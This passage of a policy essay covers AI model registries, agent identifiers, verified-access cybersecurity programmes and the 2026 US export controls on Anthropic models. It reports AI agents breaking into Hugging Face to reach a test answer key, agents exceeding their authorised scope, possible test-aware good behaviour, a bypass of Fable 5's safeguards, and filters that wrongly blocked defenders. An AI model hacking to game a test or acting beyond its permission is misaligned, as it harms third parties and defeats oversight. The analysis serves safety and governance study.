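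Whether that is a mistake depends on the filing. For recommendation algorithms, the rules support the disclaimer, since the service may already be running and the CAC checks whether the file is complete. A generative model gets its number after an assessment it can fail, so the number does reflect a judgement, however the notice describes it, though a narrower one than a buyer might suppose.

Chinese lawyers disagree about the legal status of filing. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues for treating algorithm filing as an "administrative fact", roughly an official act that records something without itself changing anyone's rights. Chinese ministries can't create new licences through their own rules, so they have some reason to call a requirement a filing. If the authority can refuse an applicant, the applicant needs to be given reasons and a way to appeal, whether the requirement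 is called a filing or a licence.

A compulsory filing can still be only a record. New York's filing is an example, because a developer can satisfy the requirement by giving truthful information about itself and making the required payment. That would change if DIGIT began withholding entries until it approved the developer's safety framework.

### Proposals for registries and licences

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Developers would give the government information about their large models in confidence. They argued mainly that officials can't regulate an industry well without knowing which models exist, and that a registry would tell them this before anyone had to agree on safety standards.

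*AI Model Registries*, by Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and colleagues (2024), proposes a registry in which developers would record each model's architecture and size, the computing power and data used to train it, and its test results. This is far more than New York's statement contains, and it would give officials some idea of whether a model could write exploits. The proposal would enforce registration mainly by requiring third parties to use only registered models, with fines as a secondary measure. A developer willing to accept a penalty of $1,000 a day would find it much harder to accept losing every law-abiding customer. Like Z.ai's licence, though, this requirement would put little pressure on anyone without a legitimate business to lose.

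*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, proposes combining registration and reporting with safety standards and ways to make developers comply. The compliance measures might include requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model, and possibly one to develop it. The argument for licensing is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards are hard to make reliable, and a model can spread quickly after release. If so, an authority that can act only after release may be too late, particularly once the weights are public.

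Critics' first objection is the burden on developers, but this is a weak objection to a registry, because few companies train models above 10^26 operations and those companies already have most of the facts they would have to report. A licence is much more of a burden because the developer has to wait for approval. A six-month review would have taken longer than the four months by which CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading US systems.

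Keeping the information secret is a more serious problem for a detailed registry, which could show competitors how a model was trained and attackers which tests it failed. McKernon and colleagues respond that the government can protect sensitive entries and need not collect everything. Those measures would help, but a database with the weaknesses of every frontier model would still be worth stealing. New York avoids most of this risk by requiring little information in its disclosure statement, but this also limits what officials learn.

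Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition. Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build the strongest models. Several of Anderljung's co-authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which explains why people were suspicious, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts small developers, who can't afford to build models above it.

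But the revenue threshold can't both cover developers of capable models and spare small developers for long. GLM-5.3 gained its cyber ability in post-training, and training gets cheaper over time, so a company with revenue well below $500 million may be able to produce a model that is good at writing exploits. New York would not require that company to register. If the state lowered the threshold to catch such companies, it would burden the small developers that the threshold was meant to spare.

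A licensing authority also needs a standard to test models against. Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues questioned in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023) whether governments had the technical and institutional means to run registration and licensing schemes. The problem is much worse for licensing, because a registry can record test results with their uncertainty, while a licensing authority has to use them to approve or refuse a model. The tests that compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, for instance, left it unclear how close the two models are. A modest registry therefore seems worth having already, but a general licence for models would need better tests than anyone has published.

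### Identifiers for agents

A registered model may run in millions of sessions at once, for different customers and with different tools. If the model breaks into a server during one session, the victim needs to find the company or person behind that session, and the model's name isn't enough to identify them.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual instances of AI systems. An instance might be one conversation with a chatbot, or one agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks) booking a flight. The identifier would link to information such as who deployed the system, whether it has a safety certificate and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They thought identifiers would be most useful where an agent can have large effects, for instance when it spends money or contacts people.

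Such an identifier is useful only if the relying party can check it. Otherwise an attacker could copy the identifier of a respectable company's agent. The standard remedy is a digital signature. The deployer signs each message with a private key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, which it gets from a source it trusts. A valid signature shows that someone with the deployer's key sent the message, but not that the agent is safe or that the key wasn't stolen.

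The recipient may also want to know whether a person authorised the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation credential links them and states what the user has allowed. An agent with permission to scan one company's servers could then prove that permission to the company, but its credential would not cover anyone else's servers.

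If such an agent reported a flaw to curl's maintainers, an identifier would let them find out which company runs it, ask that company to slow down, and ignore the agent if its last ten reports were wrong. They would still have to check whether the flaw was real. The identifier would help these overworked volunteers by letting them judge a sender by its record, but that record takes time to build up.

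Honest deployers have some reason to use identifiers, since other people may refuse to deal with an anonymous agent. Attackers will omit them or register under a false name, so an identifier limits misuse only where someone turns away agents that lack one, as some websites have begun to do. Identifiers also reduce privacy. If an agent uses the same one everywhere, the sites it visits can combine their records and work out what its user reads and buys. Using a new identifier for each session would prevent much of this, if the deployer keeps the records linking the identifiers and discloses those records only for a good reason.

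### Registries of tools

The tools that agents use to act also have registries. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common way for AI applications to discover and call outside programs, known as MCP servers. A server might search a company's files or send email. The project opened a preview of its official registry in September 2025 so that applications could find servers in one place.

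The registry stores each server's name, its version, and where to download or reach it, but not the program itself. It mainly checks that the developer has the right to use the name. To publish under a name that starts with a GitHub account, a developer has to log in to that account, and to publish under a company's web domain, they have to prove they control the domain. For a downloadable server, the registry also checks that the package contains a matching name, so that nobody can claim another person's package.

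The maintainers leave security scanning to the sites that host the packages and to other directories that build on the registry's data. They remove malware and spam when they learn of it, but they advise anyone using the data to assume little or no moderation. This policy is close to what IANA calls First Come First Served, with proof of identity added.

In the same month, the security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service, had begun copying every message to an outside address. The developer wasn't connected with Postmark, and the first 15 versions had apparently been harmless. A domain check would have stopped him from publishing under Postmark's domain, but not from publishing the same package under his own account. He would also have passed the check again when he added the line of code that stole the email.

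## How is access restricted to verified users at deployment, and at what cost?

The maintainers of the MCP registry check that a developer controls a name, but they can't see what the developer's program does afterwards. A company that hosts a model can monitor how customers use it and ask who they are before giving them more access. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes of this kind for cybersecurity. Their public models refuse many requests that security professionals make for legitimate work, but these professionals can apply for access with fewer refusals.

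Anthropic and OpenAI both started programmes for verified cybersecurity users in the first half of 2026. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, it added filters that automatically blocked high-risk cyber requests and invited security professionals to apply to a new Cyber Verification Program, according to The Stack's *Cybersecurity AI now lives in gated communities*. OpenAI already had a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In one of OpenAI's examples, an unverified user asks GPT-5.5 for an exploit for a known flaw in React, a toolkit for building web pages. The system may flag the chat and suggest applying to the programme. Otherwise the model declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that checks whether a site runs the vulnerable version.

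### From application to approval

Anthropic's programme for verified users originally offered a single level of reduced safeguards. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged it with Project Glasswing and created three tiers, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports. The upper two are for red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

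| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Also authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

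Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires an individual to have a paid account and a government-issued photo ID, and may also require a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its administrators applies for everyone. All applicants describe their security work and accept the programme's terms.

Identity checks let Anthropic hold a user responsible, but they don't establish what the user intends. Anthropic looks mostly at past work for evidence of purpose, and it asks for more at the higher tiers. A testing firm can support an application for Red Team Access with a recent credit for finding a published flaw or with an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without such proof must have been a registered business for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two certified testers. It must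 also supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's own red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Anthropic prefers records it can check independently, such as a certification body's directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

An established firm can easily produce this evidence, which an opportunist would need a long time to fake. A patient criminal group could still register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers, and an intelligence agency could do so easily. So this vetting probably works best against people with little money or time. They would also gain the most from the model, since a well-funded agency already employs people who write exploits.

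Applicants must also protect their accounts, because anyone who steals a verified account skips the vetting. For Defense Access, Anthropic asks organisations to use multi-factor login and to replace API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December it bans long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic accepts the organisation's own statement that these controls are in place.

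Applicants can use a lower tier they already qualify for while their review for a higher one continues. Reviews for Red Team Access took more than two weeks in December because of high demand. Reviews for Specialized Access take even longer, partly because the US government helps review every organisation. Members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used.

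In October, Anthropic listed reasons it might refuse an organisation access. The organisation's main business might not be defensive work, Anthropic might be unable to confirm its identity, or the authorities where it operates might be able to compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities on.

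OpenAI renamed and widened its offer in August. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers: Daybreak Blue, which it recommends to most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced research and exploit work. Both are open to approved individuals as well as organisations, so a freelance tester can apply for the kind of access that Anthropic reserves for organisations. OpenAI checks identities, asks for legal attestations and limits the approved uses. Since September it has required individual account holders to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that can't be copied remotely.

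### Loosened filters, logs and withdrawal

Approval changes what a user can get from the model. SecurityWeek reports that the public version of Anthropic's Opus 5 can look for flaws in source code, but that filters block exploit writing, break-in tests and the scanning of compiled programs. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. For verified users, Anthropic adjusts the filters to the tier. Every tier still forbids some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and even with Red Team Access, filters intervene if someone tries to deploy ransomware.

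OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier gives users GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) explains, but the refusals trained into the model remain. Daybreak Red gives users a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user requests a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Sol refused with or without the filters, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

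At most organisations with Anthropic access, an administrator then has to assign it to particular staff. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. This rule is strict, but it discourages an approved company from quietly sharing its access with others.

Anthropic also keeps records of what verified users do. Automated systems flag suspicious use, and people review the flags. The records matter because a single request is often hard to judge on its own. A request to test a login page could come from any organisation's security team, but fifty such requests aimed at fifty unrelated hospitals probably would not. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service can't join the programme through it because Bedrock doesn't support human review yet.

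If Anthropic sees a violation of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at any time and at its "sole discretion", faster than a government can recall a product.

### What the companies' tests measured

Anthropic used a benchmark called CyScenarioBench to test whether its filters treat the access tiers differently. Opus 5.5 attempted ten multi-stage attacks, five times each, under each tier's settings. Help Net Security reports the results. Without verified access, the filters blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34.

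The model's success rate with no safeguards was 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). With Red Team Access it had 34 successes, or 68%, so the remaining filters had essentially no effect on these users' success rate on this benchmark. ETV Bharat adds that Anthropic takes the 67.6% to represent Specialized Access. The Red Team and Specialized tiers therefore show very little difference here. They differ mostly in the dangerous actions that these scenarios didn't include.

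Four attacks, or 8% of the trials, succeeded with Defense Access, and a misuser can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 81% of the time. Real attempts at the same task aren't independent. A filter that stops 92% of attacks is much more useful when someone reads the logs, because a long series of blocked attacks should bring the account to a reviewer's attention.

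The benchmark contained only attacks, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored even better at the Defense tier. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the filters obstruct the malware analysis and incident response that the tier is supposed to allow. Anthropic warns approved users that the filters will sometimes obstruct such work. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* had called making safeguards both strong and precise enough "a major challenge".

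The test also did not involve any vetting, because Anthropic configured the model for each tier and ran the attacks itself. The result is therefore good evidence that the tiers differ, but no evidence that the right people are in them. A criminal who had talked his way into Red Team Access would have had the same filters as a hospital's own testers, and presumably the same 34 successes.

OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor.

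OpenAI announced a successor in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November 2026 and offered it first to selected Daybreak Red customers. The new model completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI says the new model failed only one task, which implies a test of about 20. That is enough to establish such a large difference in refusals, but too few to measure the model's capability precisely.

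### Whom vetting admits and refuses

There are no published figures on how well either company's vetting works, so this example uses invented ones. As in the earlier case, there are 10,000 applicants, and vetting stops 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly refuses 5% of the others, but now 1% of all applicants are malicious instead of 0.1%.

There are 100 malicious applicants. Vetting stops 90, and ten get in. Of the 9,900 legitimate applicants, it refuses 495 and admits 9,405. The reviewers have turned away 585 people in all, and they were right about 90 of them, or roughly 15%. In general, the share of refusals that are correct is

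C = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of applicants who are malicious, d is the share of malicious applicants whom vetting stops, and f is the share of legitimate applicants whom it refuses.

Most refusals are again wrong, because legitimate applicants are so much more common. Even if vetting stopped all 100 misusers, only about 17% of refusals would be correct. Reducing wrongful refusals from 5% to 1% would raise that share to 48%. A reviewer who wants more refusals to be correct should therefore work mainly on recognising honest people, for example by accepting more kinds of evidence.

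Vetting does much better when measured by the share of admitted applicants who are malicious. Only ten of the 9,415 admitted are malicious, about one in 940, compared with one in 100 before vetting. Whether this is good enough depends on what those ten can do before somebody notices, which depends on the filters and the logs.

Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. Suppose everyone refused in the example applies once more and the reviewers decide afresh with the same error rates. The number of legitimate people shut out falls from 495 to about 25, while the number of misusers with access rises from ten to 19. Allowing one retry seems worthwhile, but with unlimited attempts nearly every persistent misuser would eventually get in. In practice, reviewers can look at earlier applications, which makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed.

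Stolen accounts can do as much damage as bad vetting. If thieves took over one in 1,000 of the 9,405 legitimate accounts, they would add about nine misusers, nearly as many as the vetting let through. The companies' requirements for hardware keys and short-lived passwords are therefore a reasonable burden, even though they do not assess an applicant's character.

According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. To judge the vetting, outsiders would also need to know how many people OpenAI refused, how many of those it later accepted and how many accounts it closed for misuse. Publishing these numbers would not help an attacker much.

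### The investigation at Hugging Face

The best-known problem with these filters arose in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's security team wanted to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

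Hugging Face first sent the log, which was full of real attack commands and exploit code, to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

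Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (*Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026) that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. He said open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face makes money from open models, so he has a commercial reason to tell the story this way. But the company also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it reported its experience to the providers.

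The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Verified-access programmes are meant to solve this problem, and Defense Access explicitly covers incident response. But an organisation that first discovers the filters during an attack has to apply for access during the attack. Even Anthropic's two-day target is slow when an intruder moves through a network in a weekend. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and checking a capable model they can run themselves. An organisation that prefers hosted models should apply for access in advance for the same reason.

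Hugging Face could recover from the refusal because an open-weight model was available and it had the hardware to run it. A small company might not have had the hardware. The American providers' mistake would also have done more harm if Z.ai had not released the weights of GLM-5.2. Open weights make access controls on hosted models less effective because they give misusers an alternative, but they also reduce the harm when those controls wrongly block a defender.

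Vetting customers would not have prevented the attack itself. The DeepLearning.AI article explains that OpenAI's own models carried it out during a test, to reach the answer key. An agent can exceed its instructions just as badly when it works for a verified user, who may have permission to test one company's servers but not another's.

OpenAI tried to reduce this risk in GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA, relaying the trade publication CyberScoop, says the training included a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. Without the standing instructions it has in normal use, the model avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope in 99.93% of OpenAI's tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Lapses therefore fell from about 55 in every 1,000 tests to fewer than one, and with the instructions there were none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the tests, and an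 agent may behave better when it detects a familiar kind of test than it would elsewhere.

### Complaints about the lower tiers

According to Axios, many defenders had run into high refusal rates across the leading models by August. Some researchers say the tiers haven't solved this. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

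OpenAI's figures support the complaint for exploits. If Daybreak Blue raises the completion rate for advanced requests from 1.5% to only 2.0%, a researcher who needs a working exploit gains almost nothing by joining. Blue users do have a capable model. In one of OpenAI's exploit-writing benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the usual step limit. But Sol refuses requests that look dangerous, such as those involving a live system. An attacker using GLM-5.3 may therefore get more help with such requests, even though the model is weaker.

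This comparison is irrelevant to the many defenders who don't need exploits. OpenAI meant Blue for everyday work such as reviewing code, studying malware and checking patches. Anyone who needs exploits can apply for Red. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio called the two-tier system "a good first step" in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. His assessment seems fair for the August version, but the gap between the tiers is harder to defend now that the best Red model is available only to selected customers.

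The restrictions most affect independent researchers who report flaws to overworked maintainers. If lower-tier users can have the model check a flaw but not write the exploit, these researchers can either submit a report without that proof or write the exploit by hand, which is the hardest part.

### Individuals, small firms and clients

Anthropic accepts individuals for Defense Access but not for Red Team Access. The restriction has some logic, because a company has owners, contracts and a reputation to lose, and can run background checks on its staff, while Anthropic knows little about an individual beyond an ID and a record of past work. But many skilled testers work alone. They could register a company, but they would have to wait a year and find a second certified tester, unless they could offer stronger proof, such as recent credit for finding a flaw.

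Security firms also need separate approval for each service or product they offer to clients, since approval normally covers only work on the applicant's own systems. By December, Anthropic was accepting applications for services in which the firm's staff operate the model and hand over only finished work, and for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It was not yet accepting products that let customers write their own prompts, since any of those unvetted customers could misuse the model.

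People who use the model through another company's software can also have trouble requesting access. In a forum thread titled *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security applications complained that Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable in Cursor, a programming tool. Anthropic's form directed him to request access through Cursor, but he found no way to do so there. A reply in the thread said that Cursor was working on it and would serve its enterprise teams first. Anthropic now lets such platforms issue enrolment links, but customers still depend on the platform choosing to take part.

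Both companies offer defenders some benefits without individual approval. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says enterprise customers can use the model to scan their code through a product called Claude Security, and promises $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme to put the company's models into products defenders already buy from security companies. A municipal water company may well be better off with such a product than with a model its staff don't have time to learn. But a product only does what its designers planned, so it can't replace direct access to the model for researchers who work on new kinds of flaws.

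Anthropic has also tried to keep the Defense tier from being limited to large companies. Its October announcement, as translated in NexPanamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, lists regional hospitals, municipal utilities and open-source maintainers among those who can qualify. This is encouraging, but eligibility doesn't help a hospital if its only technician doesn't know about the programme.

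### Records of security work

The logs that providers use to catch misuse also contain honest users' secrets. A defender's requests may include unreleased code, stolen passwords found during an investigation, or details of unfixed flaws. Anyone who broke into the logs could use them to attack the provider's customers. Hugging Face said one benefit of running GLM-5.2 on its own systems was that no attacker data or credentials left them.

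Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the programme, except that organisations already exempt for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without data retention. Anthropic has also announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. This would lower the risk of one theft exposing everyone's records, but the exemption and the storage option do little for individual researchers because both are for organisations.

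OpenAI has told customers that they can continue to keep their Daybreak use out of model training, according to a CyberScoop report relayed by The Vanguard USA. That protects customers from having their secrets appear in a model's answers to other people. OpenAI may still keep records of their use, and it would have trouble monitoring misuse without them.

Log retention is probably the hardest of these burdens to remove, because the filters miss attacks and the provider needs the logs to discover that it has admitted the wrong person. The filters let through four of 50 attacks at the Defense tier and all of them at the Red Team tier. The provider could keep the logs for a short, published period and let staff open them only after an automated flag. That would reduce customers' exposure while keeping most of the protection.

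### Private companies as gatekeepers

A hospital or software project that is refused access may be unable to defend itself with the best available tools. Anthropic decides by its own criteria, and a refused applicant's main remedy is to apply again with better evidence. Some applicants can't improve their evidence. For example, an honest organisation may still look too risky because its country's government could demand access.

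Commercial interests complicate this, because Anthropic sells Claude Security while deciding which other security companies can build products on its models. It may decide every case fairly, and it earns money from those companies too, but a rejected competitor would have good reason to wonder whether the rivalry influenced the decision.

Someone has to decide who gets access, and the case for letting the companies do it is that they have the logs and the expertise, and would be blamed if an attack succeeded. With two large providers, a defender rejected by one can apply to the other, which gives some protection against a single company's mistake or whim. That protection is partial, because both companies look for similar evidence and may refuse the same unusual applicant.

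When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. That body could also hear appeals from applicants who were refused access, or vet defenders once for all providers. Shared vetting would save applicants time, but a wrongful refusal would deny them access from every provider, so it seems better to start with appeals.

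### Programmes for biology

Verified access also exists for biology, though not through Anthropic's cyber programme. That programme keeps the safeguards for research biology on in every tier, so a company that can use the model to test power grids still gets the ordinary refusals about pathogens. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program that offered less restricted models to vetted customers in fields such as biodefence. Companies that make DNA to order have screened their customers for much longer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, check both the sequence and the person who orders it.

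Vetting biologists may be easier than vetting security researchers. Most biologists work in institutions that already supervise dangerous experiments, so a provider can ask the institution about an applicant's purpose. There are also fewer of them, so reviewers have more time for each case. But ten misusers among 10,000 applicants would be far worse in biology than in cybersecurity, because a maintainer can send a patch to every copy of a browser within days, while a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months to develop and longer to reach everyone.

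## What happens when a government decides who may use a model?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may join their verified-user programmes, but for part of June and July 2026 the US government chose who could use the companies' newest models at all. Officials may know things about foreign hackers that a company doesn't, and they have no product to sell. But they can also cut off every user at once and keep their reasons secret.

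### A voluntary review

President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and to work with officials to select "trusted partners" for early access. The law firm Taft reports in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the original proposal was 90 days and that the White House had worried about harm to American competitiveness.

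According to press accounts such as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the 30 days come before public release. In the order itself, they come before the release to other trusted partners, so those partners might have to wait until officials have finished. In the earlier illustration, if maintainers fix half of the open flaws every three months, cutting the head start by 30 days would raise the unfixed share from 34% to about 42%, and cutting it by 90 days would raise it to about two thirds. The actual increase would be smaller if the developer needed those weeks for its own tests anyway, or if the agencies used their access to get flaws fixed.

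Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. But this limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong filters and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners.

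At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' repost of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

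Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its customers would have had trouble checking too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a company may have built the model into its sales software, coding tools or agents, which lets a foreign employee use it without logging in to Anthropic's service.

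Nationality is also weak evidence of what someone will do with a model. The letter covered foreign researchers at Anthropic but not an American criminal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that a control on foreign staff could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

### How an export licence can reach a hosted model

US export rules apply to technical information as well as goods. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign citizen in its own office, the law may treat the release as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so the rule affects an engineer on a work visa but not a colleague with a green card.

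Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had never before used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

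It is also doubtful that someone who uses a hosted model receives any technology. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, particular outputs, and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees but not ordinary customers. An output might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks.

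Remote access to a model fits export controls least well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS didn't already have it.

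The government's best reply is probably that a model can be distilled, meaning that someone can ask it a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, rejects this argument. Under the export rules, giving a foreign person in the United States a program in object code, the form a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously recover source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of extracting a model's abilities should not count as a release either. The comparison is reasonable, but Anthropic has made it harder to rely on by repeatedly warning that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities in this way.

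Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may not need to decide whether access to a model is an export until the government imposes similar controls again.

### How serious was the bypass?

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Others revealed that the reason was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, found by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Rozenshtein cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, for the government's side. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He described what the bypass enabled as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

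Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws. The flaws looked relatively simple, it said, and other public models could find them without a bypass.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. That makes the incident somewhat more serious than the first statement suggested. But all eight other models that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but officials could easily repeat the test. If the result is right, this bypass added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed.

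Officials could still have worried that a filter which failed on one request would fail on a worse one. Anthropic answers that it deliberately sets the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique got only requests within that margin past them. The US government had helped test these safeguards in the weeks before launch, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic's answer is good, but it would have been better to convince the government of it before 12 June.

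Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses on four criteria: how much they add to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need, and how easily someone could find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on what it adds to existing tools. It would probably score high on how little effort it needs, since it essentially consisted of asking the model to fix a codebase. Developers and officials would therefore have to agree on the weights as well as the criteria. Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell models or cloud services.

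On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce for its evidence. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. They also asked who could restore access and by what criteria.

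### Access by name

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list was much easier to apply than a nationality rule, because Anthropic knows which organisation an account belongs to. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted.

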